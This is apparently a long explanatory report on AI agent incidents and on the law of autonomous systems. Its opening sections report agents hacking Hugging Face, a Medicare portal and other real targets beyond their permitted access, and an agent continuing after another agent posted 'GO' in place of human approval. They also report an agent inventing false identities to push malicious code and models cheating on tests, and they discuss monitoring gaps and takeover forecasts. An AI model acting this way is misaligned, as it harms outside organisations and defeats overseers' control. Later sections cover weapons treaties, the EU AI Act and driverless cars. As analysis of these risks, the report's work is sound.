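Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised shared board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

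The agents were trying to pass their test, and the harm to Hugging Face was a by-product. Wijk and colleagues think the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the automatic scorer worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more weight on agents looking for solutions online. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents were also trying to get past a check that wasn't in OpenAI's version of the scorer, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

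Some agents declined to take part because the attack was unethical. Another paused, noting that it should not harm a real company's systems, but carried on after a second agent posted "GO", which in effect replaced human approval.

People also failed to use the controls they had. OpenAI had not applied its usual monitoring to these tests, and it says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. In late May, one of its teams had noticed agents using a message board and the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such warnings that the company missed or didn't act on.

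OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise computer systems during the same test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the public ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. This is one company's measurement on one test, but it comes closer than most evidence to separating a model's capability from the conditions it runs in.

The outside investigation had limits as well. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, though they say such agents are often unreliable. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report, but they say they noted every removal that was important to their conclusions.

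After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reviewed 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests. It found six runs, or about one in 23,500, in which a model had entered the systems of a real organisation, with three organisations affected in total. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a contractor had left the connection open. The oldest of the three models involved continued after identifying the target as real in its reasoning, while the newest stopped. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusion.

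The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found something similar in its own tests. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise, ten of which included unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Nine of those ten were among the 43 runs that used Anthropic's Mythos 5. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use.

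In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented false identities to press for its approval. The project's maintainer refused. Human control worked well here because the maintainer had time to review the code, could read it independently and had the authority to reject it. But AISI warns that in several cases human control only narrowly succeeded.

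OpenAI's agents also breached a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI found no evidence that the agents had accessed individual patients' records. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that the episode affected at least five Australian government sites, and that OpenAI notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. The company admitted that its first responses "fell short".

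None of these accounts reports a death or a physical injury. The worst effect Anthropic identified was access to passwords and a few hundred rows of a company's data, and AISI found no resulting harm in the real world. The incidents are good evidence that agents can exceed the limits people set for them, but much weaker evidence of whether agents could shut down a hospital, which none of these agents was trying to do.

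### How long can agents work alone?

An agent that can carry out only short tasks is unlikely to manage a long attack by itself. The usual measure of task length is the "time horizon", which Kwa and colleagues used and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks. It is the number of hours a human expert would need for a task that the agent has a 50% chance of completing, not the number of hours the agent runs. An agent might finish a day's human work in 20 minutes, or run for a week without completing anything.

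METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). Citing a report in The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that leading models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of the tasks that models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If that continued for a year, it would grow about tenfold, from one week to ten.

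There are several reasons for caution about these figures:

- Agents do worse where nobody can check the answer automatically. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).
- Some of the human times are estimates, as METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous reanalysis, found that the doubling time hardly changed under different assumptions, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. A 40-hour horizon might then really be anything from 17 to 92 hours.
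- Models sometimes cheat. In June, METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same way, so the result depended heavily on how it treated those attempts.

Agents also do less well in real work than on benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23 per cent in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that METR's benchmark badly overstates the length of real tasks that agents can do.

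A low success rate is less reassuring when an attacker loses little by failing. If an attack has a 5 per cent chance of working, 60 independent attempts have about a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one success. Someone could therefore attack water plants with an agent that fails 19 times out of 20, even though it would be too unreliable to run one. This calculation overstates the risk if failed attempts alert the defenders or if the attempts all tend to fail for the same reason.

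### Remove the agent or limit its power?

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) argues that developers should build highly capable systems that aren't agents, because the danger comes from combining intelligence, goals and the ability to act. Its proposed alternative, Scientist AI, would form theories about the world and answer questions with probabilities, but would have no goals of its own. It could also estimate the chance that an AI agent's next action would cause harm, and block the action if the chance was too high.

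This proposal deals directly with loss of control, but it helps less against misuse, because an accurate answer can be all that a poisoner needs. People could also turn the system back into an agent with a short program that repeatedly prompts it for the action that would best achieve some goal, then carries out each answer. Companies want agents because they save labour, so a safer design protects people only if developers choose it or governments require it.

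Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, focus more on how much power AI systems are given than on how capable they are. They think people can decide how much control to hand over, and can limit it with familiar methods such as giving a system only the access it needs, monitoring it and building in automatic cut-offs. They expect companies to be slow to trust AI with dangerous jobs, partly because accidents are expensive. They also favour making society more resilient to attacks over trying to keep powerful models from people who would misuse them.

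The main disagreement is about whether a system can gain power that nobody gave it. The Hugging Face attack supports Bengio's side, since the agents obtained access that OpenAI had tried to deny them. But many of the missing safeguards were ordinary, and monitoring would probably have caught the problem in time, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that control is technically feasible. The attack fits less well with their expectation that companies will be careful, because OpenAI had the monitoring but hadn't switched it on for these tests.

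The *International AI Safety Report*, written before these incidents, judged that AI systems did not yet have the abilities needed for loss of control but were improving in relevant areas. It also described wide disagreement among experts about how likely loss of control was. Some forecasts have since become much more alarming. In a report on Anthropic, METR concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before (with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times), mostly because Anthropic was using AI in its research. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check the conclusion.

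Zvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now considers an AI takeover possible within six to twelve months and wants development to pause. Zvi thinks it realistic but unlikely that humanity will lose control in 2027. One of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot and possibly the last. These are informed opinions, but nobody can test them against past takeovers because there have been none.

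### When must a state act on an uncertain catastrophe?

The duty to protect life normally begins when a risk is real and immediate. *Osman* concerned a known man who threatened a particular family, and *Cannavacciuolo* concerned pollution that officials had known about for decades. A catastrophe caused by AI agents would threaten everyone at an unknown time, and experts disagree about how likely it is.

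The first argument for acting early is that even an unlikely event can have a high expected death toll. If an event has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year and would kill 10 million people, it causes 1,000 deaths a year on average. Most governments would take a road hazard that killed 1,000 people a year very seriously. Trial and error also works less well for catastrophes, because rules corrected after the first one come too late to prevent it.

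Whether a danger counts as "imminent" should depend partly on how long protection takes to build. If a country needs three years to secure its hospitals' computers, a danger that may arrive in two years is already urgent. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights found a breach of the right to life where officials had failed to use such a period to prevent a disaster. Experts had warned in 1991 that methane could explode at a rubbish tip in Istanbul, and in 1993 it did, killing 39 people. The Human Rights Committee's general comment on the right to life also tells states to pay due regard to the precautionary approach, though in a passage about the environment.

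The objection is that courts have asked for a more definite threat, even where the science was much stronger. Ioane Teitiota complained to the Human Rights Committee after New Zealand deported him to Kiribati, a Pacific state threatened by rising seas. In a decision published in 2020, the Committee accepted that the danger was serious but found no violation, partly because Kiribati and other countries still had time to act in the 10 to 15 years before the islands might become uninhabitable. In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights found that Switzerland had done too little about climate change. It relied on the right to private and family life and did not decide whether the right to life applied. It also found that the four women who had sued did not qualify as victims, and let only their association bring the case.

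Judges would have particular trouble with an argument based on average deaths. The two sets of invented figures for loss of control gave results that differed by a factor of 125, and a court has no way to choose between them. If a large enough imagined death toll could make up for any lack of evidence, the state would have to act on every catastrophe that someone could imagine. Halting AI development might also delay medicines that would save lives, so a court could find it a disproportionate burden.

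The *International AI Safety Report* describes the same problem as an "evidence dilemma," in which governments that act early may adopt useless measures, while those that wait may leave people exposed. The dilemma is less severe if the law requires different measures at different levels of evidence. Requiring companies to report break-ins by their agents, or to isolate and monitor dangerous tests, is a small burden compared with a general halt, so a modest risk can justify it. *Cannavacciuolo* supports starting with such requirements, since Italy's first obligation was to find out how bad the contamination was.

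A person who sued a government today for failing to prevent an AI takeover would probably lose, but a narrower claim might have a better chance. The British government learned from its own institute that agents had acted against real people, and the Australian government learned this from its own portal, so neither could easily say it didn't know this was possible. The incidents they know about so far involve intrusions and data. If officials learned that agents had repeatedly entered the control systems of hospitals or power stations, and did nothing, they could breach the duty to protect life even if nobody had died yet.

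## What do current rules require as autonomy rises?

No general rule of international law limits how autonomous a machine may be. The requirements depend on what the machine is used for. The European Union will require people to oversee an AI system that ranks emergency calls. Britain's Parliament has decided that a car that is safe enough may drive itself with nobody at the wheel. No treaty deals specifically with drones that pick their own targets, although the law of war binds the people who launch them.

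### The Red Cross position

The most influential proposal on autonomous weapons came from the International Committee of the Red Cross in May 2021. It recommended a binding treaty that would ban autonomous weapons whose effects their users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain, as well as those designed or used to apply force against people.

For all other autonomous weapons, the Red Cross wants rules that would let armies attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, and only where no civilians are present. Armies would also have to limit how long a weapon runs, how large an area it covers and how many attacks it makes, and a person would have to be able to supervise it and switch it off in time.

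These rules don't simply get stricter as autonomy rises. A weapon that selects and fires at people for ten seconds would be illegal, while one that searches for and attacks tanks in an empty desert for an hour might be legal. Most of the limits don't depend on a supervisor reacting quickly, because commanders set them before launch. The drone that hit the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia might not have violated the ban on targeting people, but it would have violated the limits on targets and on use near civilians.

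The Red Cross bases the ban on targeting people partly on ethics, so the ban would apply even to a machine that distinguished fighters from civilians better than soldiers do.

### Directive 3000.09

The United States has had its own rules since 2012, set out in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which was revised in January 2023. The directive doesn't ban any type of autonomous weapon, but it requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials have said in the Geneva talks that no single level suits every weapon, and that human judgement doesn't require manual control. A commander's decision to launch a missile with known limits might therefore be enough.

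The directive is more specific about engineering. Controls must be easy for trained operators to understand and must show what the system is doing. Developers must test a weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for further input.

Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The review isn't required for some supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive it when there is an urgent military need.

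These rules cover several of the conditions for effective control, including information, training and a way to stop, but they set no minimum time for a decision and no maximum number of weapons per operator. The directive is internal policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking any other government.

### What the experts agreed in September 2026

Governments have been negotiating a common text in a group of experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. They were still sharply divided in March 2026, according to *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), a post from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the US Army's academy. Several states wanted binding language that would require "context-appropriate human judgment and control" throughout a weapon's life.

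The group adopted its final report by consensus on Friday 4 September, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years, its Dutch chairman, Robert in den Bosch, said the following week. His account appears in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript that isn't an official record. The meeting ran into the early hours of Saturday, but it was officially still Friday because the chairman had stopped the clock.

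The GGE on LAWS's December draft, *Rolling text* (2025), described a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. According to a United Nations transcript, the chairman explained shortly before the adoption that the group understood the words "is capable of" to apply to the whole definition, and that neither the purpose of the design nor the weapon's main function matters.

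Under the chairman's reading, a definition based on capability covers any drone that can attack by itself, even if an operator currently approves every shot. An important advantage is that an army couldn't avoid the rules by calling the autonomous mode a backup.

The chairman also explained that if people identify a particular enemy formation themselves, it is a "specific group of targets", which the definition treats differently. If they choose only a category of target and the weapon selects which objects in it to attack, the definition still covers the weapon. A drone that an army sends out to find propane tanks would therefore count as autonomous.

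The December draft would have banned the use of autonomous weapons that can't comply with international humanitarian law, or whose effects people can't anticipate and limit as that law requires. It didn't ban weapons that target people, and Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asked for such a ban in a future treaty. The draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which it spelled out in five measures:

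- A responsible chain of command, in which a person assesses what the law requires.
- Limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks.
- No significant change to the mission's settings by the weapon itself, including through learning during use.
- A way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism that makes it destroy or disable itself.
- A defined perimeter, and use against military objects only.

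Judged by the earlier evidence on supervision, this was a strong list because it relied on limits as well as on people's reactions. But governments weakened the text before adopting it. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames Russia and the United States, among others. The final version does not mention design and development, ethical considerations, or predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. In the United Nations transcript, the French delegate also listed limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission settings among the missing elements.

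Some of these cuts could lead to deaths. A commander's time limit doesn't protect people if the weapon can extend it. Engineers have to build in a recorder or a self-destruct mechanism during development, so a rule that covers only the weapon's use may come too late. Without traceability, a state will also find it much harder to explain a death.

The central phrase also changed. Both the chairman and the American delegate described the adopted requirement as "control and human judgment". Human Rights Watch had asked the group to put "human" before both nouns, presumably because "control" alone could include control by software. Italy's delegate said people could exercise judgement and control directly or indirectly. On that reading, a commander who sets limits and then loses contact with the weapon may still be in control.

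A post in the Lieber Institute's series on the law of war argues that the report does little more than repeat existing humanitarian law. That is a fair description of the bans, since attacks that can't comply with the law were already illegal. The definition is a bigger achievement, because governments had failed for years to agree on one. Another post in the series, on hacking, points out that even under formal control, an enemy can corrupt the information operators rely on, leading them to make what looks like the right decision and kill the wrong people.

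### Is human rights law in the text?

The December draft referred in places to "international law, in particular" humanitarian law, but didn't mention human rights law by name. On 1 September, Human Rights Watch welcomed similar wording because it left room for human rights. The organisation wanted explicit references but was prepared to wait for treaty negotiations to get them.

According to Human Rights Watch, the adopted version was narrowed to cover only international humanitarian law. The chairman's summary used a slightly wider phrase, "international law applicable in armed conflict", which a lawyer could argue includes the right to life, since that right continues to apply in war. Neither wording covers police forces in peacetime, so the text does not address Türk's objection to autonomous weapons in policing.

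The December draft and the right to life differ most clearly in what they require after someone has died. The draft required states to have effective internal mechanisms for investigating incidents that may have broken the law. The right to life requires an independent investigation, and an army that examines its own drone strike may not meet that standard. The experts' text can't reduce what states already owe under Article 6, so a government could follow all of it and still violate the right to life.

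### Why governments disagree

Supporters of a treaty argue that general principles leave too much open. Austria's delegate told the September meeting that states needed legal clarity because many separate national interpretations could undermine the law. The delegate added that technology was moving too fast for another round of discussion without a clear aim. South Africa's delegate thought that more than ten years of talks had brought governments close enough to negotiate.

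The United States wants more time because, its delegate said, the experts still had to work out how existing rules apply to these weapons and when a modified weapon needs a new legal review. The delegate suggested a mandate of several years, subgroups for legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges about what each army does. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* reports that in early October, Washington proposed a five-year process that would end in a non-binding instrument, while the Red Cross and campaigners wanted to finish in one year.

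About two months after the strike in Zaporizhzhia, Russia's delegate accepted that humanitarian law applies fully to weapons that use AI, but saw no convincing case for additional restrictions. He argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war. That may be true of some weapons, but Russia gave no figures to support it. He also argued that states should decide for themselves how to keep these weapons under human control, but then nobody else could say that a state has too little control.

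Turkey, home to the company that makes the Kargu-2 drone named by the UN panel on Libya, joined the consensus but set several conditions. Its delegate said that the text must not serve as a step towards a binding treaty, and that "must" in the text refers only to duties a state already has. Turkey isn't a party to Additional Protocol I of 1977, which requires its members to review the legality of new weapons. According to the United Nations transcript, the delegate also said that control doesn't mean constant direct human control in every phase, and that no state should have to share source code or training data.

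Much of this disagreement is about whether existing law is enough. That law prohibits attacks on an ordinary petrol station, so Russia is right that autonomous weapons aren't in a legal vacuum. But it doesn't specify how many hours a drone may search or whether the drone must have a radio link. Two governments could apply the principle of precaution in good faith and reach very different answers. A treaty could settle these points in advance, although it would bind only the states that joined it.

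### The vote and the Geneva conference

On 29 October 2026, the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. Excélsior reports that 163 states voted in favour, 5 voted against and 9 abstained. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus opposed it, while China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among those that abstained. The French researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde called China's position calculated ambiguity, because China says it will support a binding instrument once conditions are ripe.

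General Assembly resolutions of this kind don't create binding law. The Geneva conference the following month worked by consensus, so any of the convention's 128 parties could block a proposal. Before the meeting, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. On the opening day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates to move towards a binding instrument with clear prohibitions, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) reports.

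The seven countries failed to secure a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. Nearly 100 states had spoken in favour of negotiating one, but the United States and others opposed the mandate, according to a Swissinfo report quoted by Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. On 21 November the conference instead gave the experts two years to "elaborate" an instrument, and A News reports that they can also recommend whether it should be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding treaty was still possible, while the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

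This process will not produce a new binding rule on autonomous weapons before 2028 unless governments move much faster than their mandate requires.

Supporters could negotiate a treaty in another forum, where a majority could adopt it. Governments did this with landmines in 1997. That treaty has protected many people, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. South Africa and South Korea warned against splitting the talks between several forums. Supporters may have to choose between a strict treaty and a weaker one that the main military powers would join. Which would better protect civilians depends on whether either treaty would change how those powers behave.

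### Human oversight in European law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight more directly than any of the weapons texts. Under Article 14, developers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The oversight measures must suit the risks, the context and the system's "level of autonomy", so the requirements can increase as a system does more by itself.

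The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, ignore or reverse it, and stop the system in a safe state. The article also calls for them to remain aware of automation bias. Elsewhere, the Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

This comes close to the conditions that the evidence on supervision suggests. The largest gaps are in time and workload, for which Article 14 sets no numbers. Overseers who know about automation bias can still be affected by it. And the Act doesn't explicitly require a developer to show that overseers catch more errors than they add. A very accurate system might therefore satisfy Article 14 and still kill more people with supervision than without it.

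The duty covers several systems that lives depend on, such as those that rank emergency calls or help run water, gas and electricity supplies safely. A general chatbot isn't normally high-risk under the Act, so Article 14 wouldn't apply to most of the conversations behind the lawsuits against OpenAI. The Act largely leaves cars to separate vehicle rules.

European governments have also postponed these duties. The duties for high-risk uses, such as ranking emergency calls, were due to start in August 2026 and will now start on 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in certain regulated products were due to start in August 2027 and will now start on 2 August 2028. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

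The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An army could therefore use a program like Lavender, as the Israeli officers described it, without any of the oversight that a European hospital would need for its triage software.

The Council of Europe, the human rights organisation that includes the European Court of Human Rights, opened an AI treaty for signature in September 2024. The treaty requires states that join it to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights and to provide oversight that suits the context and the risks. They must also consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban. These duties apply to AI use by public authorities and companies acting for them, but states have more freedom in how they deal with other companies. The treaty does not cover matters of national defence.

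The main AI treaty based on human rights doesn't cover military weapons, and the experts' text on weapons doesn't mention human rights. The right to life under Article 6 still applies to autonomous weapons, but judges will have to work out what it requires without detailed rules.

### Cars without a driver

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. Under an amendment that took effect in July 2022, a vehicle meets this requirement while an automated system is driving it, if the system complies with the relevant technical rules and the country's own law.

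UN Regulation 157, which governments adopted in 2020, is an example of such technical rules. It covers Level 3 lane-keeping systems and forbids them, when active, to cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". This wording is close to the Human Rights Committee's definition of a deprivation of life, although the two come from different fields of law.

The regulation turns that phrase into a standard engineers can test. For cases where another vehicle cuts in ahead, it models a competent, careful driver who takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. At 60 kilometres an hour, the car travels about 19 metres in those 1.15 seconds. The automated system must avoid any cut-in crash that the model driver would have avoided.

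A Level 3 car still needs a person who can take over, so the regulation requires the car to check that the driver is available. If the driver doesn't respond to a takeover alert, the car must normally keep driving for at least ten seconds after the alert before it starts to stop. By comparison, Uber's test car in Tempe sounded its alert 0.2 seconds before it hit Elaine Herzberg.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further by allowing cars that never need a driver. The government must write safety principles designed to ensure that self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that their use improves road safety in Britain. A licensed operator is responsible for journeys with nobody in charge on board. The government said in 2025 that it aimed to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

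This standard is stricter than matching the average driver, who is sometimes drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo's published comparison is with ordinary human driving, so its large reduction in injuries wouldn't by itself prove that its cars meet the British test. The second requirement is useful because it also counts any extra driving that results from having the cars.

It will be very hard to prove that self-driving cars meet the standard for deaths. Britain has roughly 1,600 road deaths a year over about 330 billion vehicle miles. By the earlier calculation, a company's cars would need to drive about 620 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that they are safer than the average driver. If careful drivers are twice as safe as average, showing that the cars are safer than careful drivers would take about 1.2 billion miles. Regulators will have to approve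 cars based on simulations, track tests and less serious crashes, then monitor their safety on the road.

### A person, a safety standard or a ban

| Rule | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People who can understand, override and stop the system | No minimum time or maximum workload |
| Directive 3000.09 | Appropriate human judgement, realistic tests and senior review | The Pentagon decides what is appropriate |
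| Experts' text of 2026 | Control and human judgement when using weapons | Not binding, and limited to war |
| Red Cross position | Bans on unpredictable weapons and on targeting people, with limits on the rest | A recommendation, and might exclude a weapon that kills fewer people |
| UN Regulation 157 | No foreseeable and preventable collisions, and time for a driver to take over | Covers only certain kinds of driving |
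| Britain's 2024 Act | Safety at least equal to that of careful and competent drivers | Too few deaths to test the standard quickly |

A safety standard best fits the state's duty to protect life where regulators can measure the results. Engineers can meet it with a supervisor, better brakes or a lower speed limit, whichever saves the most people. On the roads, regulators can measure results from crash records. Armies have no comparable data, so it would be nearly impossible to check a promise that a drone is as careful as a good soldier.

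Requiring human oversight makes more sense where the person can realistically intervene. An official with twenty minutes to review a decision to cut off a family's food aid can protect that family. When an interceptor acts too fast for a person to supervise, the requirement may do harm by leading people to believe the problem is solved.

A ban is easier to justify if the possible harm is severe and neither testing nor supervision could make it unlikely, or if the objection is moral and would remain even if the results were good. Outsiders can also enforce a ban more easily than a vague duty of judgement, provided they can recognise the forbidden weapon. That is difficult with autonomy, because a permitted drone and a forbidden one may differ only in their software.

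Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues (2025) try to combine these approaches in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*. They adapt a framework from climate science, in which risk depends on how a hazard interacts with people's exposure and vulnerability to it and with the available responses. They would judge how likely and severe the harm is, place the weapon on a matrix, and set thresholds for tolerable risk.

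For the drone in Zaporizhzhia, the hazard was a warhead that homed in on propane tanks. Exposure was high because people were using the petrol station, and the operators could not respond after launch because the drone had no antenna. The same drone would be just as autonomous over an abandoned fuel depot, but the risk would be far lower. Assessing hazard, exposure and response is therefore better than applying any rule based only on whether a human is in the loop.

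The approach depends on estimates of likelihood, which are poor for weapons that armies have barely used. It also can't resolve the moral objection to letting a machine choose to kill. Blanchard and colleagues want a forum of governments, experts and other affected groups to agree on how much risk to tolerate, but they recognise that it is hard to define the community that should decide. People who live under a drone's flight path may not be represented in the forum, even though they bear much of the risk and the army that launches the drone gains most of the military advantage.
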